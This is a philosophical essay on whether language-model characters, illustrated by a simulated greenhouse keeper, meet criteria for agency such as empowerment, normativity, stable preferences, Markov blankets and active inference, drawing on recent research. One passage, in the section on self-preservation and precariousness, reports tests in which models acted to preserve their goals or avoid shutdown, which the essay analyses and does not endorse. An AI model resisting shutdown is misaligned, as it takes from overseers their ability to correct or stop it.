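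Suppose the keeper's heater has two settings and the thermometer later reads either "warm" or "cool". If each setting always produces a different reading and the keeper chooses each half the time, learning the setting removes an observer's 1 bit of uncertainty about the reading, so the keeper's empowerment is 1 bit. If results don't depend on chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the system can produce. Four settings with four different results would give 2 bits.

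In version B a user operates the heater. If the user carries out the wrong setting 11% of the time, whichever setting the keeper asks for, the request no longer removes all the uncertainty. What remains is

−0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50

so the keeper's empowerment is 1 − 0.50, or about 0.5 bit. An error rate of about one in nine costs the keeper half of its control. Empowerment also requires the system to sense its effects, so careless reporting lowers it further. If the user misreports the result 11% of the time as well, the report fails to match the request in 19.6% of cases, and empowerment falls to about 0.29 bit.

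If the user ignores the keeper and tends the greenhouse expertly, the keeper has 0 bits, even though the temperature is perfect. The keeper has the full 1 bit if the user always does the opposite of what it asks, because each request still determines the reading.

To measure this, an experimenter has to choose the keeper's actions rather than just observe them. On a cold night, the keeper may ask for heat just as the user turns up the heater anyway, so the request would match the result even though the keeper had no influence. Salge and colleagues therefore define empowerment in terms of interventions. In version B, the experimenter could replace the keeper's requests with random ones and record what the user reports.

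The same procedure can be applied to version A, the story. The experimenter can replace "lights the stove" with "opens the window" and let the network continue. If the network reliably writes a different temperature for each of eight actions, the keeper has 3 bits of empowerment inside the story. This is three times as much as a real keeper with a two-setting heater has, even though the character's actions don't change any real temperature.

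*Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, distinguishes the control a system could really have from the control it believes it has. A keeper who wrongly believed that a real heater was connected would have only the second. In the story, the keeper's actions do affect the temperatures, but one network writes both the actions and their results, so the 3 bits measure how consistently the network connects them.

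A model can control something outside its own text even when the whole exchange is in words. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, had models play the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of disks and rods, entirely in text. The written game resembles version A, but the game's rules, not the network, decide what each move does, and a model that tries to put a large disk on a small one will fail. Song and colleagues define empowerment over the underlying state of the environment instead of the text that describes it. An experimenter could improve version A by having a separate simulation calculate the temperatures. The keeper would then control something outside its own story, although the air would still be simulated.

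Song and colleagues also replace the maximum with the model's actual way of choosing actions. In their grid game, a model shut in by immovable boxes had very little of this "effective empowerment", and one that could push the boxes aside had the most. Across their games and more realistic tasks, the measure rose and fell with the models' average success. This makes it useful for comparing models, but it can mislead about regulation. It measures how much the action adds once the current state is known, so a keeper who always chose the same setting for the same state would score zero, even if this kept the greenhouse at 20 degrees all winter.

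Neither version shows that the control belongs to the character. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment, which fits the greenhouse well. If a character who wants to freeze the tomatoes replaced the keeper, the original measure would stay at 1 bit, because the maximum covers every way of choosing settings, including those the character would never choose.

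Salge and colleagues do suggest a connection with purpose, proposing that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were trying to keep their empowerment high, much as people prefer to own a corkscrew before they have any wine to open. A keeper who behaved this way would care more about having a working heater than about warm tomatoes. But this is a hypothesis about what organisms seek, and the measure itself contains no goal. A keeper who tossed a coin every hour to choose the setting would have the same 1 bit of empowerment as one who looked after the plants, and would use the heater in exactly the way that attains the maximum.

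## Normativity: whose success and failure is it?

A keeper who looks after the tomatoes seems to be trying to get something right, unlike one who tosses a coin. The normativity condition concerns this difference. Discussions of it often treat three questions as one: whether the system can fail by some norm, whether it responds to the failure, and whether the norm is its own.

Ordinary cases show that whose norm applies to a system is a separate question from whether the system responds when the norm isn't met. A clock that runs ten minutes slow fails by its owner's norm and does nothing about it. A thermostat's norm also comes from its owner, but the thermostat responds when the room is too cold. A cell that shrivels as water seeps out fails by its own norm, according to Barandiaran and colleagues, but the seeping is not a response to anything.

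### The verdict on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros give several reasons why ChatGPT fails the normativity condition. It is not precarious, so it does not degrade when it performs badly. It does not set its own goals, since the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, comes from outside. It notices its mistakes only when someone prompts it to look for them.

The complaint that language models do not respond to their mistakes no longer holds in general, as Tsui's results for reasoning models show. Dropping it weakens the verdict only slightly, because a thermostat also responds to failure without having a norm of its own. The verdict depends on the other reasons, which concern whether the norms are the system's own.

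Barandiaran and Almendros grant that a model's output looks purposeful. They call it "purpose-structured" because the training text is full of people pursuing their ends, and "purpose-bound" because fine-tuning keeps it within limits that people find sensible. When the keeper in a story closes the vents before lighting the stove, that order comes from gardeners who had reasons for it. Philosophers similarly distinguish a person's thoughts, which are about things in their own right, from a road sign, which means something only because people use it that way. On this view, a model's output derives its meaning from the training data. When a model writes out its reasoning and then follows it, the later text derives its meaning from that reasoning in turn.

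This is a plausible account of where the purposes came from. But a child's first sentences also borrow their structure from other people, so borrowing alone cannot show that a speaker has no purposes. That conclusion also requires a premise about what makes a norm someone's own.

### The argument from self-maintenance

If a system can fail, something must make one outcome a failure rather than just a different outcome. If an observer's preferences do this, the norm is the observer's. Enactivists instead ground the norm in the system's own precariousness. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a living cell needs no observer to set its norms, because some outcomes allow it to continue and others destroy it.

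A single success or failure by the norm does not have to determine whether the organism survives. A bacterium that swims the wrong way for a second does slightly worse by its own norm but survives.

The argument gives good reason to think that precarious self-maintenance is enough for a system to have norms, but weaker reason to think that nothing else could be. In his 2025 paper, Barandiaran quotes the philosopher Denis Walsh, who holds that the means depend on the goal in a goal-directed system, so that if the goal stays fixed and conditions vary, the system changes its means. A thermostat passes this test, so Barandiaran needs to add that the organisation of a metabolism holds the goal and the means together in an organism. To show that only such an organisation can do this, an enactivist has to rule out the other candidates, including natural selection and learning.

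### Norms from selection

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that a system's history can supply norms. He starts from a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, that a trait's function is the activity for which natural selection preserved it. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, whatever anyone thinks of it. But an effect can explain why something persists without being its function. For example, a leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who tries to repair it. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in restricting functions mainly to what natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised.

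An enactivist can reply that a norm has to depend on what a system is now. Suppose that lightning in a swamp produced an exact replica of a living adult. The replica would have no history of learning or selection, and Butlin accepts that it would not immediately be an agent. On the enactive account, it could fail from the first moment, because it would need air and food and might not get them. This view seems better, because if the replica were suffocating, it would be odd to say that nothing had gone wrong for it yet.

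The reply works less well for organisms that act against their own survival. A Pacific salmon stops eating when it returns to its river, swims upstream, spawns and dies. Reaching the spawning ground looks like success for the salmon, although the journey uses up its body. Natural selection easily explains why this counts as success. An enactivist could say that the lineage maintains itself, but then the norm no longer comes from the individual fish, and self-maintenance was brought in to show how it could.

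For a character, selection might mean that a company tries ten descriptions of a greenhouse keeper and keeps the one whose tomatoes do best. That description would then have the function of keeping tomatoes healthy, and it could fail at this. Having a function would not make the keeper an agent, because a heart also has a function and Butlin does not count hearts as agents.

### Goals from learning

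Butlin thinks that a whole system acquires goals through a particular kind of learning. He contrasts AlexNet, which learned to label images, with a program that learned to play Atari games. In training, AlexNet labeled an image and was then corrected, and its answer didn't affect which image came next. The game-playing program was never given the right move, only the change in the score. Each move affected what appeared on the screen next, so the program had to learn moves that would raise the score later.

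It did this by a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the program adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the action that looks best there, and *γ* is the weight given to later rewards.

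Suppose a program runs a greenhouse, all its estimates start at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and each adjustment removes half of the error. On the first night, it closes the vents at dusk and receives no reward. At midnight it turns on the heater, the seedlings survive, and the episode ends with a reward of 10. The estimate for the heater rises to 5. The next evening, closing the vents again brings no immediate reward, but it leads to a situation that is now valued at 5. The error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for closing the vents rises to 2.25. The program is learning to close the vents because doing so leads to a situation in which it can earn a reward.

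Butlin counts a system as an agent if its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and that serves to promote some form of feedback over a whole episode. He still counts the system as an agent after training stops, because that learning still explains what it does. But a second system trained on labelled examples to copy its moves would not be an agent.

Networks trained only to predict text fail this test, since their predictions do not affect the text they see next in training. Butlin mentions that developers also fine-tune some language models by reinforcement learning, but he does not say whether this makes them agents. The answer partly depends on what counts as one action. If each token is an action, each changes the context for the next, and a reward for the finished reply can teach the network to choose early tokens for their effect on later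 ones. If the whole reply is one action and the exchange ends there, training resembles a bandit problem, in which a system only learns which of several options brings the most reward. Butlin says systems built for such problems are not generally agents. Training on long tasks with tools removes most of this ambiguity, because the result of one action becomes the input for the next.

An enactivist could reply that a developer chooses the reward, just as a developer chooses the loss function. This reply is weak by itself, because the bird in Butlin's example, which learns to eat red pellets because they taste good, did not choose what tastes good to it either. A better reply is that the bird will starve if it keeps choosing badly. A network's dispositions persist during training only if they earn reward, which is a little like precariousness. But the training program, not the network, preserves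 them, and once training ends they remain in place however badly the network performs.

Butlin might not disagree, as he uses "norm" for any non-arbitrary standard of better or worse performance. His account explains how a system can fail and why its behaviour suits a certain end, and it applies to machines that the enactive account excludes from the start. He does not try to show that anything is at stake for the system, so his account does not meet Jonas's demand that a purpose come from a need.

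### The parity argument

Sebo's warning against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans suggests a general argument. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, and their parents and teachers gave them manners, a language and often a religion, yet we still regard people as having norms of their own. An outside origin should therefore not disqualify the norms that a character gets from a prompt or from training.

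The 2009 definition already contains an answer, since it allows a norm to originate in society as long as an individual adopts it. Barandiaran and colleagues add that success or failure by the norm has some effect on the individual, for example on a socially constructed identity. On this view, the norm's origin matters less than how breaking it affects the individual.

That is a good answer to the parity argument, but it gives up a popular objection to AI agency, since anyone who accepts it can no longer dismiss the keeper's goal simply because a user typed it. It also leaves "some effect" very loose. If any effect will do, a keeper who lets the temperature fall meets the condition, because the context records the failure and that record affects what the keeper says next. If the effect has to threaten the individual's existence, a person who makes a small grammatical mistake has broken no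 norm of their own. Enactivists need a standard between these two. Their best option is probably to consider a person's norms together, since someone who stopped observing nearly all of them would lose much of who they were.

### Where a character's norms come from

The keeper's most obvious norm comes from the prompt, which specifies 20 degrees. In version C, the keeper can fail by this norm and respond to the failure. But failing does not harm the keeper, since a night of frost leaves it unchanged.

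Other norms come from training. A developer may have reinforced honest answers, so that the keeper reports the temperature accurately even when the news is bad. On Butlin's account, any resulting goal would belong to the whole system that learned by interacting, here the network and its sampling loop. The default assistant has some claim to share the goal because it was the speaker in much of that training, but a greenhouse keeper who first appeared in this morning's prompt has a much weaker claim.

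The keeper's own earlier text is the best candidate for the source of a learned goal that belongs to the character. In version D, the keeper might try several night temperatures, record how the plants respond and write a rule never to go below 12 degrees. It would have learned this from the effects of its own settings, and a different keeper voiced by the same network might have written a different rule. Butlin would still ask what gives this learning its function, and the answer would probably be the network's training or the programmer who provided the notes.

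A rule of this kind can also behave like a habit, persisting partly because the keeper follows it. Each night that the keeper follows the rule adds another example to the context, which can make the network more likely to follow it again. If the keeper often breaks the rule, the examples start to favour breaking it. The rule would fade with neglect, but the keeper could carry on without it.

### Failing a role or leaving it

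Suppose the keeper leaves the heater off all night and writes about the moon instead. The keeper may have failed, it may have stopped existing, or the network may now be producing a different character.

With people, the body helps to separate these possibilities. A gardener who neglects the plants for a night is still there the next morning to regret it. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) mentions the idea that someone whose values change radically has become, in a meaningful sense, a different person. Even then, the same living body continues. A character has no such body. If its dispositions are all that make it who it is, any departure from them threatens to replace it with a new character. It could then never fail, because whatever the text said next would fit the new character.

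One solution is to identify the character with the thread, as Chalmers does with his virtual entities. The greenhouse keeper then survives any change of personality and can fail by the norms it had before the change. But a thread can contain several characters, and a villain who enters the story does not fail by the keeper's norms.

It seems better to consider how much else about the character stays the same, since one of its many dispositions can lapse while the rest continue. If the keeper still talks like the keeper, remembers the tomatoes and turns the heater back up in the morning, it has failed and recovered. If it changes its target to 18 degrees because the plants do better, it has revised one norm to serve another. If nothing in the later text resembles the keeper, the keeper has ended, and any failure belongs to the larger system that was supposed to voice it. Some cases in between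 will have no clear answer, which is a reason to doubt that a character's norms are as definite as a cell's.

### Evidence on stable preferences

This way of telling failure from replacement assumes that characters have fairly steady preferences. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues argued that language models do. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mazeika's team had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, then fitted a utility to the choices, which is a number for how much a model values each outcome. The fit was more coherent in larger models and held under rewording and translation into seven languages.

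Trhlik and colleagues suspected that these checks were too mild, because users normally ask a model to choose something while it is doing a task. They tested five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a bare question and on the same question within four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script). Across 50 outcomes, the broad ordering of categories held, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model traded two goods at ten to one on the bare question, the rate within a writing task might therefore be about 25 to one, or only 4 to one. Choices about self-preservation, harm and fairness between groups were among the most sensitive to context.

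When the five models ranked 15 countries on qualities such as culture and beauty, all of them leaned further towards the richer countries of the Global North when asked the bare question than they did on average across the tasks. When writing the video script, they all leaned further towards the Global South than they did on average.

These shifts show that an experimenter who asks one question without context learns about the assistant in only one setting. The assistant may still have preferences. A human ghostwriter would also make different choices in a student's essay and a stranger's video script, and the script requires the model to speak as the user.

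Ajayi and colleagues tested coherence in another way. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had the model choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A set of seven passed only if the model chose each version at least as often as any worse one.

| Model | Series passed without reasoning | Series passed with reasoning |
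|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a series that rises overall still fails if it falls at a single step, even from 50% to 48%. Even so, the largest model did worse than the middle one in both conditions, which counts against the idea that coherent values simply emerge with scale. Reasoning improved the results, which is more encouraging for a character like the keeper, who could write out its reasons before each setting.

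Other results depend on how the experimenter asks. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short and long answers. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) examined whether models' stated preferences match their choices in particular situations, and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that research of this kind has found substantial divergence. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies a more basic check to 30 models that chose between earlier and later rewards. If a choice changes when the options swap places, the model is responding to the layout and has not expressed a preference. Changing the scenario around the choice shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected others.

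This leaves open whether a preference belongs to the network or to the character. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers had each network choose between tasks as the default assistant, then found a direction in its activations that predicted which tasks it favoured. In Gemma, strengthening this direction on one task and weakening it on the other moved the rate at which the first task was chosen from about 1% to about 99%.

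The same direction also carried information about other characters. With the assistant, it scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, and with an evil character it did the reverse. The evil character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.146), but the measure built from the assistant's choices still predicted them with a positive correlation of 0.243. The prediction is weak, but it suggests that different characters partly share a mechanism for evaluating tasks and use it to favour different things. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences beneath all the characters, which is mild evidence against the shoggoth view.

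They also added instructions such as "you adore cheese", and the measure tracked the resulting changes in choice with a correlation of about 0.95 on the relevant tasks. The network therefore seems to represent a liking assigned by an instruction in much the same way as one that came from training. If so, looking inside the network will not easily reveal which preferences are the character's own. This supports the parity argument as far as mechanism goes, but it leaves open what depends on satisfying the preference.

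### Self-preservation and precariousness

In some tests, language models have acted to preserve their goals or avoid shutdown. Resisting an operator in this way shows at most that a model treats shutdown as an outcome to prevent. It does not show that something is at stake for the model in the sense of precariousness, because an idle model does not break down as an idle cell does.

A system may avoid shutdown for reasons unrelated to any need. It must keep running to finish a task, so avoiding shutdown can serve a goal that someone assigned. Training text also contains many characters who do not want to die, and a network can continue their stories. A system can also be precarious without resisting anything, like a plant that wilts when nobody waters it.

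Someone could try to give the keeper a real need by making it pay for its own electricity with money from selling tomatoes. If it neglected the plants, the money would run out and the computer would stop. This dependence is less artificial than a rule that deletes lines from the notes, since no computer runs without power. But the keeper would stop without falling apart. Like a character in a paused conversation, it could continue as soon as somebody paid the bill.

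## Markov blankets as a test of where a character ends

On the enactive account, a system's boundary depends on what the system does to keep itself going, and a character does little of that. Proponents of active inference instead locate the boundary by looking for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. This test doesn't require showing that the system maintains these variables or needs anything, so a character might have a blanket even if it fails the individuality condition.

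### Conditional independence

The definition is an equation:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The vertical bar means "given". Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside, and vice versa.

The simplest case is a chain of three variables with two values each. Suppose the air in a greenhouse is equally likely to be cold or warm. A thermometer reads "low" or "high" and is right 90% of the time. A keeper who sees only the thermometer switches a heater on after 80% of low readings and 20% of high ones, and otherwise switches it off. For now, we ignore the heater's effect on the air.

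If we don't know the reading, we can predict the heater's state much better by knowing whether the air is cold or warm. The heater is on with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 when the air is cold, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 when it is warm. But if we know that the reading is low, the heater is on with probability 0.8 whether the air is cold or warm. Given a low reading, the air is cold with probability 0.9, and the probability that the air is cold and the heater is on is 0.72, which equals 0.9 × 0.8, as the equation requires. The same holds for the other combinations, so the reading is a blanket between the air and the heater.

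In a diagram of causes and effects without loops, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, *The Markov blankets of life*, 2018). The other causes are included because, once we know the effect, they can be evidence about the variable. Suppose that both the heater and the sun affect the temperature in the greenhouse at noon. If the greenhouse is warm and the sky is overcast, the heater was probably on, although the weather and the heater don't affect each other.

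### From a statistical screen to the edge of an organism

Kirchhoff and colleagues divide a blanket into sensory and active states. The outside affects the sensory states, which affect the inside, and the inside affects the active states, which affect the outside. The inside does not directly affect the sensory states, and the outside does not directly affect the active states. For a brain, the sensory and active states are those of the sense organs and the muscles. For the keeper in version C, they would be the sensor reading and the heater setting.

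A cell is a distinct thing only as long as a Markov blanket separates its states from those of its surroundings. Kirchhoff and colleagues infer that a cell whose blanket deteriorates ceases to exist, and they describe living as conserving a blanket. Friston (2013) had argued in *Life as we know it* that blankets inevitably form where forces are short-range, because distant particles then affect each other only through the particles between them. He added that the states inside a blanket will appear to model their surroundings and act on them in ways that preserve the whole.

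Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that having a Markov blanket is not enough to make a system autonomous. When two pendulum clocks hang from the same movable beam, the motion of the beam is a blanket between them, but nobody would call a pendulum autonomous. They therefore also require an autonomous system to select its actions by their expected consequences, which allows it to modulate its coupling with its environment. This requirement is close to interactional asymmetry. A blanket is still necessary for autonomy, so the test could exclude a character that lacks one.

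A Markov blanket does not have to coincide with the skin. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes how a user who hands some control to an intelligent tool shrinks their own blanket, because they no longer control certain actions or attend to certain sensations. A user who replaces version B of the greenhouse with version C shrinks their blanket in this way when they stop reading the thermometer and working the heater.

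### The transcript as a blanket

A network has an unusually clean blanket, which is its context. It computes the probabilities for the next token from the context and its fixed weights, so

p(next token | context, user's circumstances) = p(next token | context)

When the user in version B types "16 degrees", they may have read the thermometer correctly, misread it or never entered the greenhouse. The air temperature differs between these cases, but the keeper's reply has the same probabilities in each as long as the context is the same. The transcript therefore screens the network off from the user, with the user's words serving as sensory states and the generated words as active states.

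The transcript still carries a lot of information. For example, a user in a hurry may make more typing errors, and the network can respond to those. *The Severance Problem* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model it sees only what the user types and lists the user's body, history and stakes as unknown. Such a prompt might make the network assume less about the user, but it only adds text to the blanket.

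A character's past also affects what it says next only through the transcript. As *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes, most popular transformer models depend only on the tokens so far. The rest of a reply therefore has the same probabilities whether the network generated the first half or somebody pasted it in, as long as the speaker markers are the same. If a user forges a week of the keeper's log, the keeper will carry on as it would from a genuine log with the same text.

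The visible conversation may be only part of this blanket. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that store information about a user and add some of it to each request. Two users who type the same words may then receive different answers, so the blanket must also include the added information. If a service sends some messages to a different network, the blanket must include the choice of network too.

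### Two characters behind one blanket

Suppose the story in version A has a second character, a night watchman who wants to save fuel. The network computes both characters' lines from the same context, so the transcript forms a boundary around the computation that produces them both but does not separate one character from the other.

The keeper and the watchman are not separate in the way that two people in a real greenhouse would be. Suppose the opening of the story mentions a can of fuel that the keeper has hidden under a bench. A real watchman could learn of it only by finding it or through something the keeper said or did. In the story, the network writes the watchman's next line from text that mentions the can. A capable network will probably write a watchman who doesn't know about it, as a novelist would, but the secret can still affect what he says.

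We can test for a leak by changing only the keeper's secret, so that the can is now behind the door, and leaving everything the keeper has said and done the same. The probabilities of the watchman's next lines should not change. If he becomes more likely to look behind the door, the keeper's words and actions do not form a Markov blanket between the secret and the watchman. A network might well pass this test with one secret and fail it with another. Even a consistent pass would be weak evidence of two agents, since a careful novelist also prevents such leaks between characters.

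A program could enforce the separation by giving each character its own context and passing only spoken lines between them. Then the watchman's lines could not depend on where the can was until the keeper gave some sign of it. But the programmer would have drawn that boundary, and could draw the same one between a translation task and an arithmetic problem.

A spam filter has a Markov blanket for the same reason a network does. Once we know the text of a message, the filter's verdict does not depend on whether the sender was a swindler or a friend. The message is the sensory state and the verdict is the active state. Kirchhoff and colleagues can accept this, as they accept that pendulums have blankets, but it means that the transcript's role as a blanket is no evidence of agency in the network, let alone in a character.

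### Looking for a boundary inside the network

If two characters in one context, such as a keeper and a watchman, have separate Markov blankets, the separation must lie in the network's internal states. One group of activations would carry the keeper's dispositions and another the watchman's, and the two groups would affect each other only through a third group.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy here. The full context fixes every activation, so once we know the context, learning one activation adds no information about another. Any two groups then count as independent, whatever they do. A useful test would have to condition on less than the whole context, or intervene. For instance, researchers could alter the keeper's group while holding the third group fixed, and check whether the watchman's group changes.

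Some results from open models suggest that the internal states of different characters overlap. Gilg and colleagues found that a single direction in a network's activations helped predict the choices of both the default assistant and an evil character. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis is also a single scale on which every character has a position. Characters could still have separate states for other traits or in other networks.

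Finding states that resemble a character might not be enough in any case. As a network reads a text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache and uses them to process later tokens. The context normally determines what the cache contains, but researchers can alter the cache directly. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) does this with characters such as Nurse Reyes, a deadpan emergency-room veteran, and Priya, an anxious new programmer. It reports that internal representations can align with a persona without the text expressing that persona.

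The paper measures which persona the text expresses by counting phrases typical of each character. One test question is about a sourdough starter that died, and both "starter" and "dead" are on the nurse's list, so any sensible answer would score slightly as the nurse. The paper therefore bases its claims about identity on Priya's phrases, which do not overlap with the question.

### A boundary in the model or in the world?

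The best-known criticism of this use of blankets is that it mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the world. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish two ideas that share the name. Pearl blankets, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are a tool for calculation. To estimate one variable, a statistician can ignore everything outside its blanket. Friston blankets are supposed to be physical boundaries between agents and their environments. The success of Pearl blankets in statistics does not support the claim that blankets are physical boundaries.

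Much of the criticism concerns a simulation in Friston's 2013 paper of particles moving in a fluid. Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, defined the eight most densely connected as the inside, and traced their causes and effects to find the blanket, which looked like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the particles also exerted Newtonian forces on one another, which the analysis leaves out without explanation. They find the membrane unsurprising because the forces are short-range. More importantly, researchers have to choose what is inside before they can find a blanket.

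Their example of the knee-jerk reflex shows that a Markov blanket can include things that are hardly part of a patient's boundary, such as a doctor's hammer. The spinal neurons that make the leg kick respond both to a tap from the hammer and to a command from the patient's brain. If we treat the command as the inside, the blanket includes the spinal neurons because the command affects them, and the hammer because it affects them too.

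We have the same freedom with version D of the keeper. If we choose the network as the inside, the notes belong to the blanket. If we also put the notes and the earlier text inside, as the keeper's memory, the blanket consists of the sensor and the heater. We could also draw a blanket within the network, because the activations at any one layer, taken over the whole context, screen the later layers off from the earlier ones. A network with 80 layers has dozens of such blankets, and we cannot use the equation to pick one of them as the edge of the keeper.

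Bruineberg and colleagues leave open the possibility that blankets mark real boundaries, but they argue that this claim needs further premises, which would provide most of its support. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that the two uses are easy to confuse, but they think a sharp division neglects the positions between them. *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling whether minds extend beyond the individual.

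The criticism applies less strongly to the transcript than to the simulated fluid. Engineers built the network to receive its input as tokens, so the transcript reflects how the system works, not just how someone chose to model it. The transcript is therefore a real boundary of the computation, but a further premise would still have to connect that computation with one character.

### How many systems have a blanket?

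Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) raised a more technical problem in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* They examined very simple systems, with linear equations, random noise and weak connections. In each system, sensory and active states carried every influence between the inside and the outside, yet in most cases those states did not form a Markov blanket.

Feedback is the reason. Suppose we let the heater warm the air, and we know only the present reading and setting. What the heater did an hour ago affected both the warmth of the greenhouse now and the keeper's record of past settings, so we can still learn something about the greenhouse from the record that we can't learn from the present reading and setting.

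For weak connections and equal noise, Aguilera and colleagues calculate the remaining link between inside and outside. If each part is a single variable, the link is approximately proportional to

(sensory → outside) × (sensory → inside) + (active → outside) × (active → inside)

where each arrow stands for the strength of a direct effect. If the four strengths, in that order, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, and there is no exact blanket. The sum is zero if the sensory states affect only the inside and the active states affect only the outside, but stronger connections generally bring the link back. A linear model of version C would have a link of this kind, because the heater warms the air and the keeper also reads its own past settings.

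Active inference derives from the free energy principle. Aguilera and colleagues found that deriving this principle requires both a Markov blanket and a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living system. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine blankets with interactional asymmetry. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines the problem in two standard models of non-equilibrium systems.

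The transcript avoids the problem with feedback because the network has no memory outside the context, and the context contains the history of the exchange as well as its latest line. The blanket is therefore exact by design. This is a strange result for a test meant to find the boundaries of living things, since a spam filter that keeps no record of earlier messages also has an exact blanket, while a living cell, with all its feedback, may have only an approximate one.

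Heins and Da Costa (2022) accept in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* that separating the inside from the outside does not guarantee a blanket, and they work out when it does. They argue that whether such systems are rare depends on what we assume about real ones. If each part of a large system interacts only with its neighbours, most possible connections are absent, and the terms that would link inside to outside very likely vanish. They leave it to later work to check whether realistic systems meet this condition.

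That is a reasonable defence for particles, and perhaps for cells in a tissue, but it helps little with characters. As *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) points out, an ordinary language model can attend to its entire context whenever it predicts a token. The keeper's first line can therefore affect the watchman's next line directly, however much text lies between them. The same paper describes a model that must predict its answer from its written reasoning alone, so that the reasoning screens the answer off from the question. If the keeper were built this way, only its notes would connect one hour with the next. In version D, the earlier readings and settings also remain in the context, so the notes alone do not separate the keeper from its past.

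## Active inference and contact with a world

A Markov blanket shows where influences enter and leave a system, but even a spam filter has one. Active inference adds an account of what an agent does at that boundary. The agent has a model of how hidden conditions outside it produce what it senses (a generative model), and it keeps the mismatch between this model and its senses small. Language models are an awkward case for the theory because their training makes them good at predicting their input but gives them no way to change it.

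### Free energy term by term

Proponents of active inference measure the mismatch as free energy:

F = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

Here *o* is the system's observation, *s* is the hidden state of its surroundings, *p* is its generative model, and *q*(*s*) is its current beliefs about *s*. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares *q*(*s*) with *p*(*s*|*o*), the beliefs its model implies given *o*. The divergence is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. The second term is the surprise, which is large when the model assigned *o* a low probability.

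Because the first term is never negative, free energy is never smaller than the surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* therefore describes it as an upper bound on surprise. The bound is useful because many systems cannot calculate surprise directly, since they would have to add up the probability of the observation over every possible hidden state. *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* points out that machine learning researchers use the same quantity with its sign reversed, under the name "evidence lower bound".

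Suppose the greenhouse keeper's model gives warm air a probability of 0.9, and the thermometer is right 90% of the time. The model then gives a low reading a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so a low reading has a surprise of 1.71. After that reading, the keeper should consider cold and warm air equally likely. If it still gives warm air a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.37 and the free energy is 2.08.

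The keeper can lower this figure in two ways. The first is perception, in which it changes its beliefs about the air to fifty-fifty. This removes the divergence and leaves 1.71, which no further change of belief can reduce. The second is action. If the keeper turns on the heater and the thermometer comes to read high, which has a probability of 0.82 under the model, the free energy falls to 0.20 once the keeper has updated its beliefs.

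The 0.9 in this example is an unusual belief because it works as a goal and does not come from the greenhouse's record. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a forum post about language models, explains that the theory usually gives humans "fixed priors", beliefs that act like wants. Treating a want as a belief has a drawback in this example, because the keeper's hope for warmth makes it partly distrust the thermometer.

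### Ranking actions by expected free energy

To choose between actions, an agent has to consider observations it has not made yet. Active inference ranks actions by their expected free energy, which we can write as

G = −(expected log probability of the outcome under the agent's preferences) − (expected information gain)

and the agent favours the action with the lowest G. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* calls what an action achieves its pragmatic value and what it reveals its epistemic value.

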